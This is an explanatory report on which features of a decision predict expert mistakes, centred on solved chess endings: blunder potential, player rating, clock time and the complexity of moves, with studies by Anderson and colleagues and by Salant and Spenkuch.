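# Predicting when experts make mistakes: which features of a decision signal error

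## What counts as a mistake and how it is established

Research on predicting human error studies when people choose wrongly and which features of a decision, visible beforehand, are associated with wrong choices. It draws on psychology, computer science and the engineering of safety-critical industries. Most recent work needs a long record of decisions by skilled people and an independent way of telling which of those decisions were right. Chess provides the largest such record. Other studies look at doctors, judges, baseball umpires, pilots and nuclear plant operators.

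A strong chess player with a few seconds left on her clock has an endgame she can win by force. Of her twenty legal moves, one keeps the win and nineteen let her opponent escape with a draw. An observer could say before she moves that an error is likely, because most of her options are mistakes, the right move may not look right, she has almost no time to think, and she is probably tired after several hours of play. Researchers want to know how much each of these factors helps predict error.

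The example is invented, but the best players in the world do get into positions like it. In May 2026, at a tournament in Oslo, the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer reached a queen ending with an extra pawn against the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju. According to The New Indian Express' *Norway Chess*, a computer at one point put Keymer about 12 pawns ahead, and he had more time left than Gukesh, though both were short of it. The pawn stood two squares from becoming a queen for at least an hour, but the game ended in a draw after 144 moves. According to Colodro's *Norway Chess* (2026), chess programs still assessed the position as winning for Keymer as late as move 133, but it was "extremely difficult to convert for a human being".

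### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

An error is a choice that leaves the person worse off, as measured by a reference system. The reference system is whatever supplies the right answer, such as a complete solution of the problem, a superhuman program, a sensor or a later outcome. Chess players usually reserve the word "blunder" for serious errors.

An error is a bad decision, not a bad outcome, and one often occurs without the other. In August 2026 Keymer played a semifinal against the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu. With seconds left, Praggnanandhaa made a 34th move that The Indian Express' *Uber cool Praggnanandhaa's audacious Pawn adjust seals Keymer's fate* calls a positional blunder, and the computer's score swung three pawns in Keymer's favour. Keymer made a worse blunder one move later, and Praggnanandhaa won. Outside games, it is common for a good decision to turn out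 badly. A doctor may rightly send home a patient who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious illness, and learn a week later that the patient had it.

Predicting the right answer is a different task from predicting that a person will miss it. In ordinary machine learning, a program learns to produce the right answers by training on problems whose answers are known. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) describe training a program on both the correct decision and the one a human made in each case, so that it learns to recognise where a human is likely to go wrong. Either ability can exist without the other. A chess program may find the winning move at once and yield no estimate of whether Keymer will find it. The grandmaster Wesley So, commenting on the August semifinal, said that Keymer "loses a hundred or two hundred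 rating points" once he is down to three minutes, which forecasts error without naming a move. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in the results that people get from positions computers assess as equal.

### Where the right answer comes from

The most certain standard for judging a move is a complete solution of the game. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result (win, draw or loss) if both sides play perfectly from there on. Game theorists call this result the minimax value. By this standard, a move is an error if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. A player in a lost position therefore cannot err, and Anderson and colleagues exclude such positions from their data.

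Nobody has computed the minimax value of the starting position. For positions with few pieces, programmers have computed all the values and stored them in databases called tablebases, which they build backwards:

1. The program lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks those in which one side is already checkmated.
2. It marks as won every position from which the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
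3. It marks as lost every position in which all the player's legal moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, moving further from checkmate each time, until a pass adds nothing new. Whatever remains unmarked is a draw.

The table for an ending can be built only after the tables for the endings it can turn into through captures and pawn promotions. Since 2018 tablebases have covered every ending with up to seven pieces, some 424 trillion positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial table for eight pieces, which the free chess site Lichess now offers. It holds only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practice. It shows that Tigran Petrosian, playing White, had a winning position in a 1976 game that he drew with Viktor Korchnoi. It also includes a position from the 1984 world championship match, for which analysts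 needed about thirty years to establish that only one move, a bishop move, held the draw.

Even a complete solution can mislead in two ways. First, players may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is how Keymer's game ended, so a table computed without this rule can list a position as won when it is in practice a draw. Anderson and colleagues judge the effect on their data negligible. Second, the minimax value treats all moves with the same result as equally good. Two moves may both keep a draw while one of them sets the opponent much harder problems, and the 2016 conference version of *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* suggests that choosing the move that is easier to answer could count as a softer kind of blunder. Most research does not use this refinement.

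For positions with more pieces, researchers use engines, which are chess programs far stronger than any human. An engine searches ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Its scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how far its score falls below that of the engine's best move.

Engines sometimes make mistakes, which can be counted directly in solved endings. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, tested the two leading engines on positions with three to five pieces. With search switched off, Stockfish chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. A small amount of search sharply reduced mistakes in the four endings where they tried it. Engines normally search far more, so these rates overstate their errors in normal use,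 at least in simple endings.

Where no solution exists, an engine's scores can still be checked for contradictions. For example, rotating a board without pawns does not change its value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, rotated and mirrored 200,000 such boards and compared Leela's scores, which run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The scores for the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. Composed puzzles can be harder still. *Chess AI* (2021) records that Stockfish 14 at first scored a famous one, Plaskett's Puzzle, 2.84 pawns in favour of the wrong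 side. Such failures were rare even then, and engines have improved since. They matter much more to a study that rests on a handful of positions than to one that averages over millions.

An engine returns a number, so researchers have to decide how large a loss counts as an error. They often convert scores into winning chances, because a pawn that matters a great deal in a level game hardly matters to a player who is twelve pawns up. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) estimates from Stockfish's scores how likely a human is to win, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) counts as a blunder any move that lowers the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. A different cut-off would label a different set of moves as errors. Anderson and colleagues object that an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, so labels taken from its scores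 mix the player's mistakes with the engine's quirks. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accepts engine scores as "a robust heuristic" without claiming that they are the truth, which seems sensible.

Sensors are the next most certain way to establish a mistake. A camera system that tracks a baseball can show whether the umpire called the pitch correctly. Its measurements have some error, which matters most for pitches at the edge of the strike zone, where people also find the call hard. Sensors can settle a question only when the right answer is a physical fact. A flight recorder shows what the aircraft did, but not whether the pilot should have turned back.

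Later outcomes are the weakest standard for judging whether a decision was a mistake, but they are often the only one. Whether a patient turned out to have had a heart attack, or a released defendant committed a crime, is some evidence about the decision, but it also depends partly on chance. Some outcomes are never observed. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction of reoffending if the suspect is in jail. This is known as the selective labels problem.

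### Difficulty, skill, time and surrounding conditions

In November 2026 Gukesh lost the fifth game of his title match against Javokhir Sindarov after offering an exchange of queens that he did not need. Observers explained the move in three ways. Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship* reported that his "sense of danger seemed to abandon him". The grandmaster Judit Polgar, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Sindarov pounces on Gukesh's mistake, bags first win of World Championship*, said that he "cracked because of the time pressure". Another grandmaster, Peter Svidler, said the position could mislead a player who relies on concrete calculation, because each line he works out ends in a rook ending that he thinks he can hold, and so he feels safe. The first explanation attributes the mistake to the player, the second to the clock and the third mostly to the position, and one game is not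 enough to decide between them.

Psychologists have long suspected that people too readily attribute differences in performance to the individual and overlook the situation, a tendency they call the fundamental attribution error. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the idea of bounded rationality, that people decide with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and so settle for choices that seem good enough. On this view, errors should be concentrated in problems that exceed those limits, whoever faces them.

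Anderson and colleagues sort the possible predictors of error into difficulty, skill and time, and find that difficulty predicts errors best in solved chess endings. A position's difficulty is how likely its own features are to lead to errors. In any setting with a fixed list of options, one can ask how many there are, how many are wrong and how hard each is to evaluate.

For skill, chess has an unusually good measure in the Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's past results. Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and players above 2500 or 2600 are among the world's best. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as 0.5, a player rated *D* points above the opponent can expect to score

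1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Wesley So's remark, taken literally, would mean that Keymer in time trouble scores about 0.36 or 0.24 per game against an opponent who is normally his equal. In Oslo Keymer's rating was 2759 and Gukesh's 2732, a gap worth an expected 0.54 points, which tells an observer almost nothing about whether Keymer would win that particular ending. The rating is an average over every kind of position a player meets. It also depends on the pool of opponents, and Lichess keeps a separate rating for each time limit.

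Time pressure refers only to the time a player has left on the clock, not the time she chose to spend on a move. A player may think for a long time because the move is hard, and then err for the same reason. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) isolates time pressure in a program that imitates human players. On 183,426 boards from real time trouble, the program blundered less often when the researchers gave it a clock showing ample time instead of the true one.

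The fourth group, surrounding conditions, covers everything except the problem, the person and the clock, such as noise, the air in the room, the stakes or an injury. The effects of these conditions are hard to see in single cases. On the day of Keymer's long draw, Alireza Firouzja beat Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the field, with an injured leg stretched out on a chair, although he said that playing this way took more energy than usual. Surrounding conditions are useful for research because an experimenter can sometimes change them while keeping the person and the problem the same.

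### Why chess

Psychologists studied chess players long before the computer records existed. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud over positions. He also found that masters could rebuild a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed that this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random, which suggests that much of a master's skill comes from remembering many patterns. Their studies were small, however, and expert errors are too rare to study well in small samples.

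According to Anderson and colleagues, a model system for studying error needs a very large number of decisions recorded with their circumstances, a task that is hard even for experts, and correct answers that a computer can work out. Chess meets all three requirements. Their study used about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, an older site for amateurs. Lichess had over a billion games by 2020, and players were adding more than a million a day. The same endgame position turns up thousands of times, so researchers can compare how strong and weak players handle an identical problem. This is hardly possible in a hospital, since no two patients are quite the same.

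In chess, both players see the whole board, luck plays no part, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. But a doctor may know something about the patient that the records omit, and two good doctors may want different things for the same patient. Findings from chess are therefore a source of hypotheses about other professions, which need to be tested in those professions.

### Rare errors and how to score a prediction

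Skilled people are right most of the time, which complicates any claim to predict their mistakes. The base rate is how often errors occur in ordinary conditions. Anderson and colleagues found roughly 300,000 blunders in a set of 6.6 million decisions in solved endings, a base rate of about 4.5%. A rule that always predicts "no error" would be right more than 95% of the time on that set but would never identify a blunder. Programs that learn to guess a player's next move drift towards the same rule. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model systematically underpredicts blunders because they are too rare to carry much weight in training.

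Researchers therefore often test a predictor on equal numbers of errors and non-errors, where guessing scores 50%. The share it gets right on such a test is its balanced accuracy. This measure allows fair comparisons between predictors, but it is a poor guide to how many warnings would be false in real use. If a predictor has a balanced accuracy of 75%, and is equally accurate on errors and non-errors, then among 1,000 ordinary decisions with 45 errors it would flag about 34 of the errors and about 239 sound decisions, so only about one warning in eight would precede a real error.

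## Solved chess endings: the share of losing moves

The cleanest evidence on what makes skilled people err comes from chess endings that computers have solved. Anderson and colleagues studied decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and from about a million international tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted every position with six or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and used a tablebase to look up which legal moves were errors.

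They left out lost positions and those in which every legal move kept the result. If a position came up more than once in a game, they used only its first appearance. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by elite players. They had the player's rating for each decision and, for the amateurs, the seconds left on the clock. Most games on the amateur server are very fast, and the analysis concentrates on the most common format, in which each player has three minutes for the whole game.

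### Blunder potential

To measure the difficulty of an ending, Anderson and colleagues first counted the legal moves in a position (*n*) and how many of them were errors (*b*).

Positions with at most three possible errors are common in the data, and so are positions with only one correct move. On average, players do not find that one move easily, although it is often obvious, for example when there is only one way to recapture a piece. For a given number of legal moves, the error rate generally rises with the number of possible errors, right up to positions with only one correct move. Among those positions, it also rises with the number of legal moves, since there are more wrong moves to choose from.

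The two counts combine into a single number, the blunder potential, β = *b*/*n*. It is the chance that a player who picked a legal move at random would make an error. Part of its link with actual errors is therefore plain arithmetic, because there are more ways to go wrong when β is high. If people moved at random, their error rate would equal β exactly. Real players do much better than that, and a simple model describes roughly how much better. Suppose a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given error. Give each error a weight of 1 and each sound move a weight of *c*. The errors then weigh *b* in total and the sound moves *c*(*n* − *b*), so the chance of an error is

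*b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*) = β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of an error divided by the chance of a sound move. A random mover's odds of erring are β/(1 − β). In the model they are

(1/*c*) × β/(1 − β),

so playing skill divides the odds of a random error by *c*. The best fit is *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the elite. If half the moves are errors, a random mover has even odds of erring, an amateur has odds of 1 to 15 (one decision in 16, or 6.3%) and an elite player odds of 1 to 100. At β = 0.9 the random odds are 9 to 1, which become 9 to 15 for the amateur. That is an error rate of 37.5%.

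| Blunder potential | Random mover | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Elite players (*c* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 55.9% | 16.0% |

In the last row, a player has twenty legal moves and only one keeps the win. On the fitted formula, an amateur misses that move more than half the time, and an elite player misses it about one time in six. The error rate rises fastest when the share of losing moves is already high. For amateurs, it rises by about 3.5 percentage points as the share goes from 0.3 to 0.5, and by about 18 points as the share goes from 0.9 to 0.95.

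These figures are averages from a curve with one free parameter, which the researchers say captures the shape of the data qualitatively. Individual positions scatter widely around the curve. The model is related to quantal response in game theory, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. It simplifies by treating every error alike, whether the player turns a win into a draw or into a loss.

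In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) examined about 227 million endgame decisions by nearly 250,000 experienced Lichess users. They counted a mistake whenever a player who had a winning move available chose a drawing or losing one. Mistakes became more frequent as the share of winning moves fell, which confirms the earlier result on a different site with about nine times as many decisions. The mix of bad moves also mattered. Replacing one losing move with a drawing one raised the frequency of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points on average, or 14% of the mean rate. A move that gives up a win for a draw is presumably harder to recognise as bad than one that loses. Once they controlled for the mix, the number of legal moves made practically no difference, as expected from the formula, where *n* drops out.

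### Rating against position

In both collections the error rate falls smoothly as ratings rise and levels off among the strongest players. To compare the effect of rating with that of the position, Anderson and colleagues grouped positions by blunder potential, rounded to the nearest tenth, and plotted error rate against rating within each group. The curves are almost parallel on a logarithmic scale, so a given gain in rating removes about the same proportion of errors at every level of blunder potential. It therefore prevents the most errors in the positions with the highest blunder potential.

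The curves also hardly overlap. Amateurs rated 1200 err less often than amateurs rated 1800 who face a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Among the elite, small increases in blunder potential likewise have a larger effect than the gap between 2300 and 2700. Players rated 2700 err more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 do at β = 0.3. This comparison is looser than the others because the elite played tournament games and the amateurs played three-minute online games, and because the two groups have ratings from different pools.

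In the fitted formula, a step of 0.2 in blunder potential multiplies the amateur error rate by at least a little over two. If a player rated 1200 still errs less often than a player rated 1800 whose position is one step higher, then 600 rating points cannot cut the error rate on a single move by much more than half. Yet the Elo formula gives a player with a 600-point advantage an expected score of 0.97 per game.

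Players' ratings help predict who will win a chess game, but the position is a much better guide to whether the next move will be a mistake. Differences in error rate add up over the many decisions in a game. If one player errs on 4% of moves and another on 8%, the first has a 44% chance of making twenty moves in a row without an error, and the second has a 19% chance. The psychologist Robert Abelson found something similar in baseball in 1985. A player's batting average explains very little of the variation in what happens in any single turn at bat, but it counts for a lot over a season.

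The study may somewhat understate skill. Online players mostly meet opponents close to their own rating, and a strong player's opponent will usually resign a hopeless ending that a beginner would play on to checkmate. The endings that strong players actually play are therefore probably harder than average. Comparing positions with the same blunder potential corrects for part of this, but two positions with the same share of errors can still differ in how hard those errors are to spot. Only comparing players in exactly the same position corrects for it fully, and the researchers did this on a smaller scale.

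### The clock

In the three-minute games, the error rate at every rating barely changes until a player has about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, and then it climbs steeply. At ten seconds, error rates range from about 5% to about 7.5% depending on the player's rating. In the last moments they all converge near 11%, so skill helped least when time was shortest. Extra time brought a larger relative improvement to higher-rated players. Salant and Spenkuch found the same on Lichess, where more thinking time reduced mistakes more for players with an official title, such as master or grandmaster, than for others.

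Time, like skill, matters less than the position. Players rated 1500 to 1599 with 8 to 12 seconds left err less often than similar players who have more than a minute left but face positions with a blunder potential (β) 0.2 higher. An easier position can even outweigh a disadvantage in both skill and time. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left err less often at β = 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left do at β = 0.8.

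The flat part of the curve shows that extra time on the clock does little to prevent errors when players don't use it. People playing three-minute chess make most endgame moves almost at once. In nine of the most frequent positions, the median time spent was 0.735 seconds, so a player with ninety seconds left and a player with twenty may both move within a second. The data cannot show how many errors a minute's thought would prevent, because hardly anyone in these games stopped for a minute.

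Comparing blunder rates at different clock readings also mixes the effect of the clock with that of the position, since the positions that arise in time trouble differ from the others. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* avoids this by giving its human-imitating program a false clock. On positions from real time trouble, in games of several speeds, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the program 11.4%. With a comfortable clock, the program's rate fell by about a fifth, to 9.0%. On a broader sample, its rate rose from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. These figures are not directly comparable with those from solved endings, because an engine graded the moves and the player was simulated. Still, they suggest that the clock has a real effect, but a smaller one than a 0.2 step in blunder potential.

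Players make more errors on moves they spend longer on. Among players with at least 20 seconds left, nearly instant moves were errors 4% of the time, while moves that took more than three seconds were errors over 8% of the time. Players probably spend longer on harder moves, and the extra time does not fully make up for the difficulty. Each additional second is associated with about the same increase in the error rate at every player rating. An observer who knew nothing about chess could use the time spent on a move to help predict errors.

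### Three prediction tasks

To compare how well difficulty, skill and time predict errors, Anderson and colleagues trained simple models on players' decisions. They used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, performed almost identically. For the first task, they took the 6.6 million amateur decisions from the 320,000 most frequent positions and balanced the number of errors and sound moves, which left about 600,000 decisions.

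Besides the counts *b* and *n*, the researchers gave the predictors measures based on the opponent's replies. For each legal move, they counted the possible replies and how many of these would be errors. The idea is that a mistake is hard to recognise if it is hard to punish. When most replies to a bad move would themselves be errors, the move may look playable. Looking more than one reply ahead did not improve the predictions further.

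| What the predictor knows | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Nearly all of the accuracy in predicting errors comes from the difficulty of the position, and mostly from one number, the share of losing moves. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty does not improve accuracy. For the elite games, which lack clock data, accuracy was 77%, again entirely from the basic measures of difficulty.

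In the second task, the researchers held the numbers of legal moves and errors fixed, so blunder potential was the same for every decision. The measures that look at the opponent's replies then reached 70% accuracy on average, and adding ratings and time raised this to 71%. Difficulty therefore depends on much more than the share of bad moves. When only one move is correct, players err more often if the wrong moves are hard to punish, as the reasoning above predicts. When only one move is wrong, players err less often if that move is hard to punish. Anderson and colleagues do not have an explanation for this reversal.

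The third task held the position fixed. The researchers took the 25 positions with more than 500 errors each and tested how well players' ratings and time separated errors from sound moves within each position. Ratings alone averaged 62% accuracy, time alone 54%, and both together 63%.

Ratings add nothing in the first task but are the main predictor in the third, partly because of how accuracy works. A predictor must answer yes or no, and on a test where half the cases are errors, it should answer yes whenever the ordinary chance of an error is above the base rate, about 4.5% here. On the fitted formula, the average amateur reaches that rate at a blunder potential of roughly 0.41. Every position with a single correct move is above this threshold, since its blunder potential is at least 0.5, and most positions with three errors or fewer are below it. If 600 rating points change the odds of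 an error by a factor of about two, the threshold is about 0.33 for a 1200 player and about 0.5 for an 1800 player. Comparatively few decisions fall between those values, so the rating changes the estimated probability for every decision but seldom changes the yes-or-no answer, which is all that accuracy measures.

When all players face the same position, its difficulty doesn't distinguish their decisions, and a player's rating is almost the only feature left that does. The 62% is still modest, which suggests that a single move depends largely on factors other than rating and time remaining.

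The ranking of difficulty, skill and time therefore depends on how much each varies among the decisions studied. Skill would have counted for more if the researchers had pooled amateurs and elite players in one test. The gap between amateurs (*c* = 15) and elite players (*c* = 100) is so large that an elite player at β = 0.87 errs about as often as an amateur at β = 0.5. In a profession where nearly everyone has similar training and cases range from trivial to very hard, difficulty would probably matter most, as it does here. The order could well differ where cases are uniform and staff range from trainees to veterans.

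### Positions where stronger players err more

For the most frequent endings, Anderson and colleagues plotted the error rate against rating for each exact position, counting mirror images as the same position. In many positions the error rate falls as ratings rise, as expected. In several others it stays about constant, and in some, stronger players err more often than weaker ones. The researchers call these last positions skill-anomalous.

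In the anomalous positions shown, strong players cannot be giving up something now for a later gain, because the player to move has a forced win and can do no worse than draw whatever happens. Strong players might move faster in these positions or reach them with less time, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only players who had at least ten seconds left and thought for longer than the median. The data became noisier, but every position stayed in the same category.

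Their suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, comes from developmental psychology. Children learning English often say "spoke" correctly, then switch to "speaked" once they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "spoke". In one type of simple algebra problem, nine-year-olds do worse than both seven- and eleven-year-olds. An improving chess player might similarly learn a rule that is right in most endings and apply it in one where it fails. If so, errors should become rarer again at still higher ratings, but too few very strong players reached these positions to check this.

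The researchers report several such positions among the most frequent endings but do not estimate their share of all endings. They are probably a small minority, because errors fall regularly with rating at every level of blunder potential. Even so, an error predictor that always lowers the estimated risk for a more experienced person will be wrong in cases like these, where experience misleads people.

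### The opponent's previous move

The chance of an error in a chess position apparently depends on how the position came about, even though the best move does not, apart from rare cases involving the rules on draws. For positions that appeared often enough, Anderson and colleagues compared the error rates after the two most common moves by which the opponent had reached the position. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of these positions, and by at least 20 in more than 1%.

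Some of this is certainly chance. Positions were included if they appeared at least 50 times after each of the two moves. In a position with exactly 50 of each and a true error rate of 5% after both, the measured rates would still differ by 5 points or more about a quarter of the time. A 20-point gap would almost never arise by chance in such a position, but it would arise about one time in 25 if the true rate were 30%. Most positions presumably appeared far more often than the minimum, so chance does not explain all of the gaps, but the figures overstate how often the previous move matters. The comparison also does not control for players' ratings, and stronger and weaker players may tend to reach the same position by different moves.

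Later work gives independent but indirect evidence that history matters. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes Maia, a program trained to predict people's moves, which was about 3 percentage points more accurate when it was also given the previous six moves by each side. *Otter* reports a gain of 5.24 points from the last 20 moves. Both results measure how well a program predicts people's moves, and earlier moves can reveal a person's plan without making an error more likely.

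Anderson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the effect. The course of the game may have drawn the player's attention to one part of the board. According to Gobet (2018), in *Errare humanum est*, players who face an unexpected move often keep thinking in a way that suited the previous position. Or the previous moves may reveal how well the two players understand this particular ending, which a rating averaged over all kinds of positions cannot show. A player who has just carried out the first steps of the right plan probably knows the next one. In that case, the previous moves help predict errors but don't cause them.

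### Other kinds of position

Chess endings with six pieces are a small and unusual part of chess. Players have few pieces to distract them, and each move can be rated only as a win, a draw or a loss. Textbooks cover many of these endings, and some players will know the right method by heart. The first prediction task used only the most frequent positions, which supply about a quarter of the amateur decisions. Blunder potential may not predict errors as well in a crowded middlegame, where a typical mistake loses part of an advantage rather than changing the result.

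Some evidence suggests that difficulty is a stable property of positions outside endings too. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* covers 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish judges to be level, in about 16 million appearances on Lichess. It measures how far White's results in each position depart from what the players' ratings predict, separately in two non-overlapping groups of accounts. The departures are small, typically about two percentage points of White's score, but a position that favours one side in the first group tends to favour the same side in the second. The slope between the two measurements is 0.69, where 1 would mean that the departures carry over in full and 0 that they are noise. The side that does worse also spends more time thinking.

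Players choose their openings and may be stronger than their rating in the lines they like, so the skew may be partly due to the players who reach a position rather than the position itself. This is much less of a concern for six-piece endings, which few players can steer towards from the opening.

### A feature that requires the answer

Computing blunder potential (β) requires knowing whether each legal move is an error. In solved endings, a warning based on β is therefore less useful than the tablebase itself, which can show the player exactly which moves to avoid. A predictor meant to help people in positions that haven't been solved needs a substitute for β.

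Anderson and colleagues tested how well people can judge a position's difficulty without the solution, using an online quiz advertised on two chess forums. Each question showed two endings with White to move, along with both players' ratings and remaining times. White went on to err in one of the two games, and participants had to say which. About 720 people gave roughly 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time. The trained predictor was right 79% of the time on the same kind of pairs. Its accuracy on single decisions was lower, at 75%, because comparing two positions is easier than judging one.

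The participants could use everything they knew about chess, while the predictor got almost all its accuracy from a single ratio. But that ratio came from a perfect solution of the position, which the participants did not have. They were also forum volunteers who answered about eight questions each, without any training in the task. They still reached 69%, which suggests that chess players can see a good part of what makes an ending dangerous on the board.

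The researchers then tried to predict the participants' guesses. This was harder than predicting the errors themselves, but blunder potential was again the most useful feature. So the participants' sense of danger at least roughly followed blunder potential, even though they had no way to calculate it.

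## Solved chess endings: good moves that are hard to evaluate

Blunder potential depends only on how many moves are errors, so it treats all the sound moves in a position alike. In an example from Salant and Spenkuch, White has 23 legal moves, and three of them win. White can force checkmate in 19 moves after one of these, 21 after another and 47 after the third, counting the moves of both sides. The blunder potential is 20/23, or 0.87. It would still be 0.87 if all three wins took 47 moves, although most players would presumably find a win much harder to spot.

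### Two ways of choosing

*Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) presents a theory of choice in which every option has a value, meaning how good it is, and a complexity, meaning how hard it is to judge. The paper replaces their 2022 working paper and appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. The person choosing cannot observe an option's value directly. She forms an impression of it that contains random error, which tends to be larger for more complex options. In the simplest version, her impressions follow a bell curve centred on the true value, and complexity increases only the standard deviation.

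How she uses these impressions depends on her rule for choosing. One rule is satisficing, which comes from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. A satisficer has a minimum standard and examines the options one at a time, in no fixed order. She takes the first that seems to meet the standard, or the last one she examined if none does. Simon observed in 1955 that a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. A maximiser instead examines all the options, or at least several, and takes the one that looks best.

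Both rules can lead to errors, and it is hard to tell from someone's choices which rule they are using. Salant and Spenkuch found a situation in which the two rules lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a player has two winning moves, A and B, and a drawing move, C. A win is worth 1 and a draw 0. Her impressions of A and B are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and her impression of C anywhere between −1 and 1. As a satisficer, she accepts any move that seems worth more than 0.5. Now suppose B becomes harder to evaluate, so that its true value is still 1 but her impression of it can fall anywhere between −1 and 3.

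| Chance of choosing | Satisficing, before | Satisficing, after | Maximising, before | Maximising, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wins, unchanged) | 43.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| B (wins, becomes harder) | 43.8% | 37.5% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| C (draws) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

When one winning move, B, becomes harder to evaluate, a satisficer chooses the other winning move, A, more often and a maximiser chooses it less often. B now looks acceptable to the satisficer 62.5% of the time, down from 75%, so she rejects it more often and often ends up with A. To the maximiser, B now seems to be worth more than 2 a quarter of the time. A never does, so B must beat A in those cases. B also looks terrible more often, but A gains less from this than it loses, because the maximiser sometimes chooses C instead. If A and B were the only moves, A's gains and losses would cancel exactly.

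People are more likely to choose the drawing move under either rule. We can therefore expect more errors when good options are hard to evaluate, without knowing which rule people follow.

### Depth and width

To apply the theory to chess, Salant and Spenkuch needed to measure each move's complexity. They reasoned that a move is harder to evaluate if more can happen after it. They could not count every possible continuation for billions of moves, so they used two substitutes. Depth is the number of moves until checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. Width is the number of replies the opponent has immediately after the move. Together, depth and width measure what this report calls option complexity.

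Depth comes from tablebases and exists only for winning and losing moves, because a draw has no checkmate to count towards. The average winning move in their data had a depth of about 26 and a width of about 7.

A program can compute width, but not depth or blunder potential, in positions that nobody has solved, because counting the opponent's replies requires only the rules of chess.

### The classification experiment

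In April 2023, Salant and Spenkuch tested whether depth and width make moves harder for people to judge. They recruited 3,966 online chess players through advertisements and forum posts, and their website checked that each had an account on Lichess or Chess.com. Each participant saw up to 25 endings, one at a time, with a single legal move highlighted, and had to say whether that move won, drew or lost. Participants had a randomly set limit of 5 to 45 seconds per position and knew that the three answers were equally likely. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift cards. The researchers had registered their hypothesis and main analysis in advance.

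The participants were wrong 37% of the time, compared with two-thirds for random guessing. A one-standard-deviation increase in depth (about 14 moves) raised the error rate by 9.0 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in width (about five replies) raised it by 2.0 points.

Deep moves might occur more often in confusing positions, so the researchers also compared different moves by the same piece on the same board. They had not registered this analysis in advance. It showed a stronger link with depth, at 1.07 points per extra move of depth, compared with 0.62 in the raw data.

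The evidence for width is weaker. Across all participants, moves with more replies were harder to classify even after the researchers controlled for depth. Among the Lichess users, whom they weighted to resemble the players in their field data, the effect of width was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero once they held the position and depth fixed. This estimate is also less precise because there were fewer Lichess users.

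Participants in the experiment judged moves without choosing one, so the results show that people misjudge complex moves more often, regardless of how they choose among the moves they have judged.

### What players chose in real games

The field data are the working paper's 227 million Lichess decisions, made by about 237,000 players. The data exclude each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions, so everyone included had a good deal of practice. Each position had at least one winning move and at least one that gave up the win. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves won. Players still chose a drawing or losing move 6% of the time, about a quarter of the rate for random moves. They went on to win 31% of the time after such a mistake, compared with 74% after a winning move.

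The games were mostly fast, and half of the moves took about a second or less.

To isolate the effect of complexity, Salant and Spenkuch compared positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, and the same depths for every winning and losing move except the one being studied. They also allowed for differences between players. When a winning move was one standard deviation deeper (about 18 moves), players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose it. This is a very large effect, since they chose the average winning move only 16.7% of the time. The effect presumably flattens out for the deepest moves, because a probability cannot fall below zero. The chance of an error need not rise by as much, because a player who passes over a deep win often plays an easier one.

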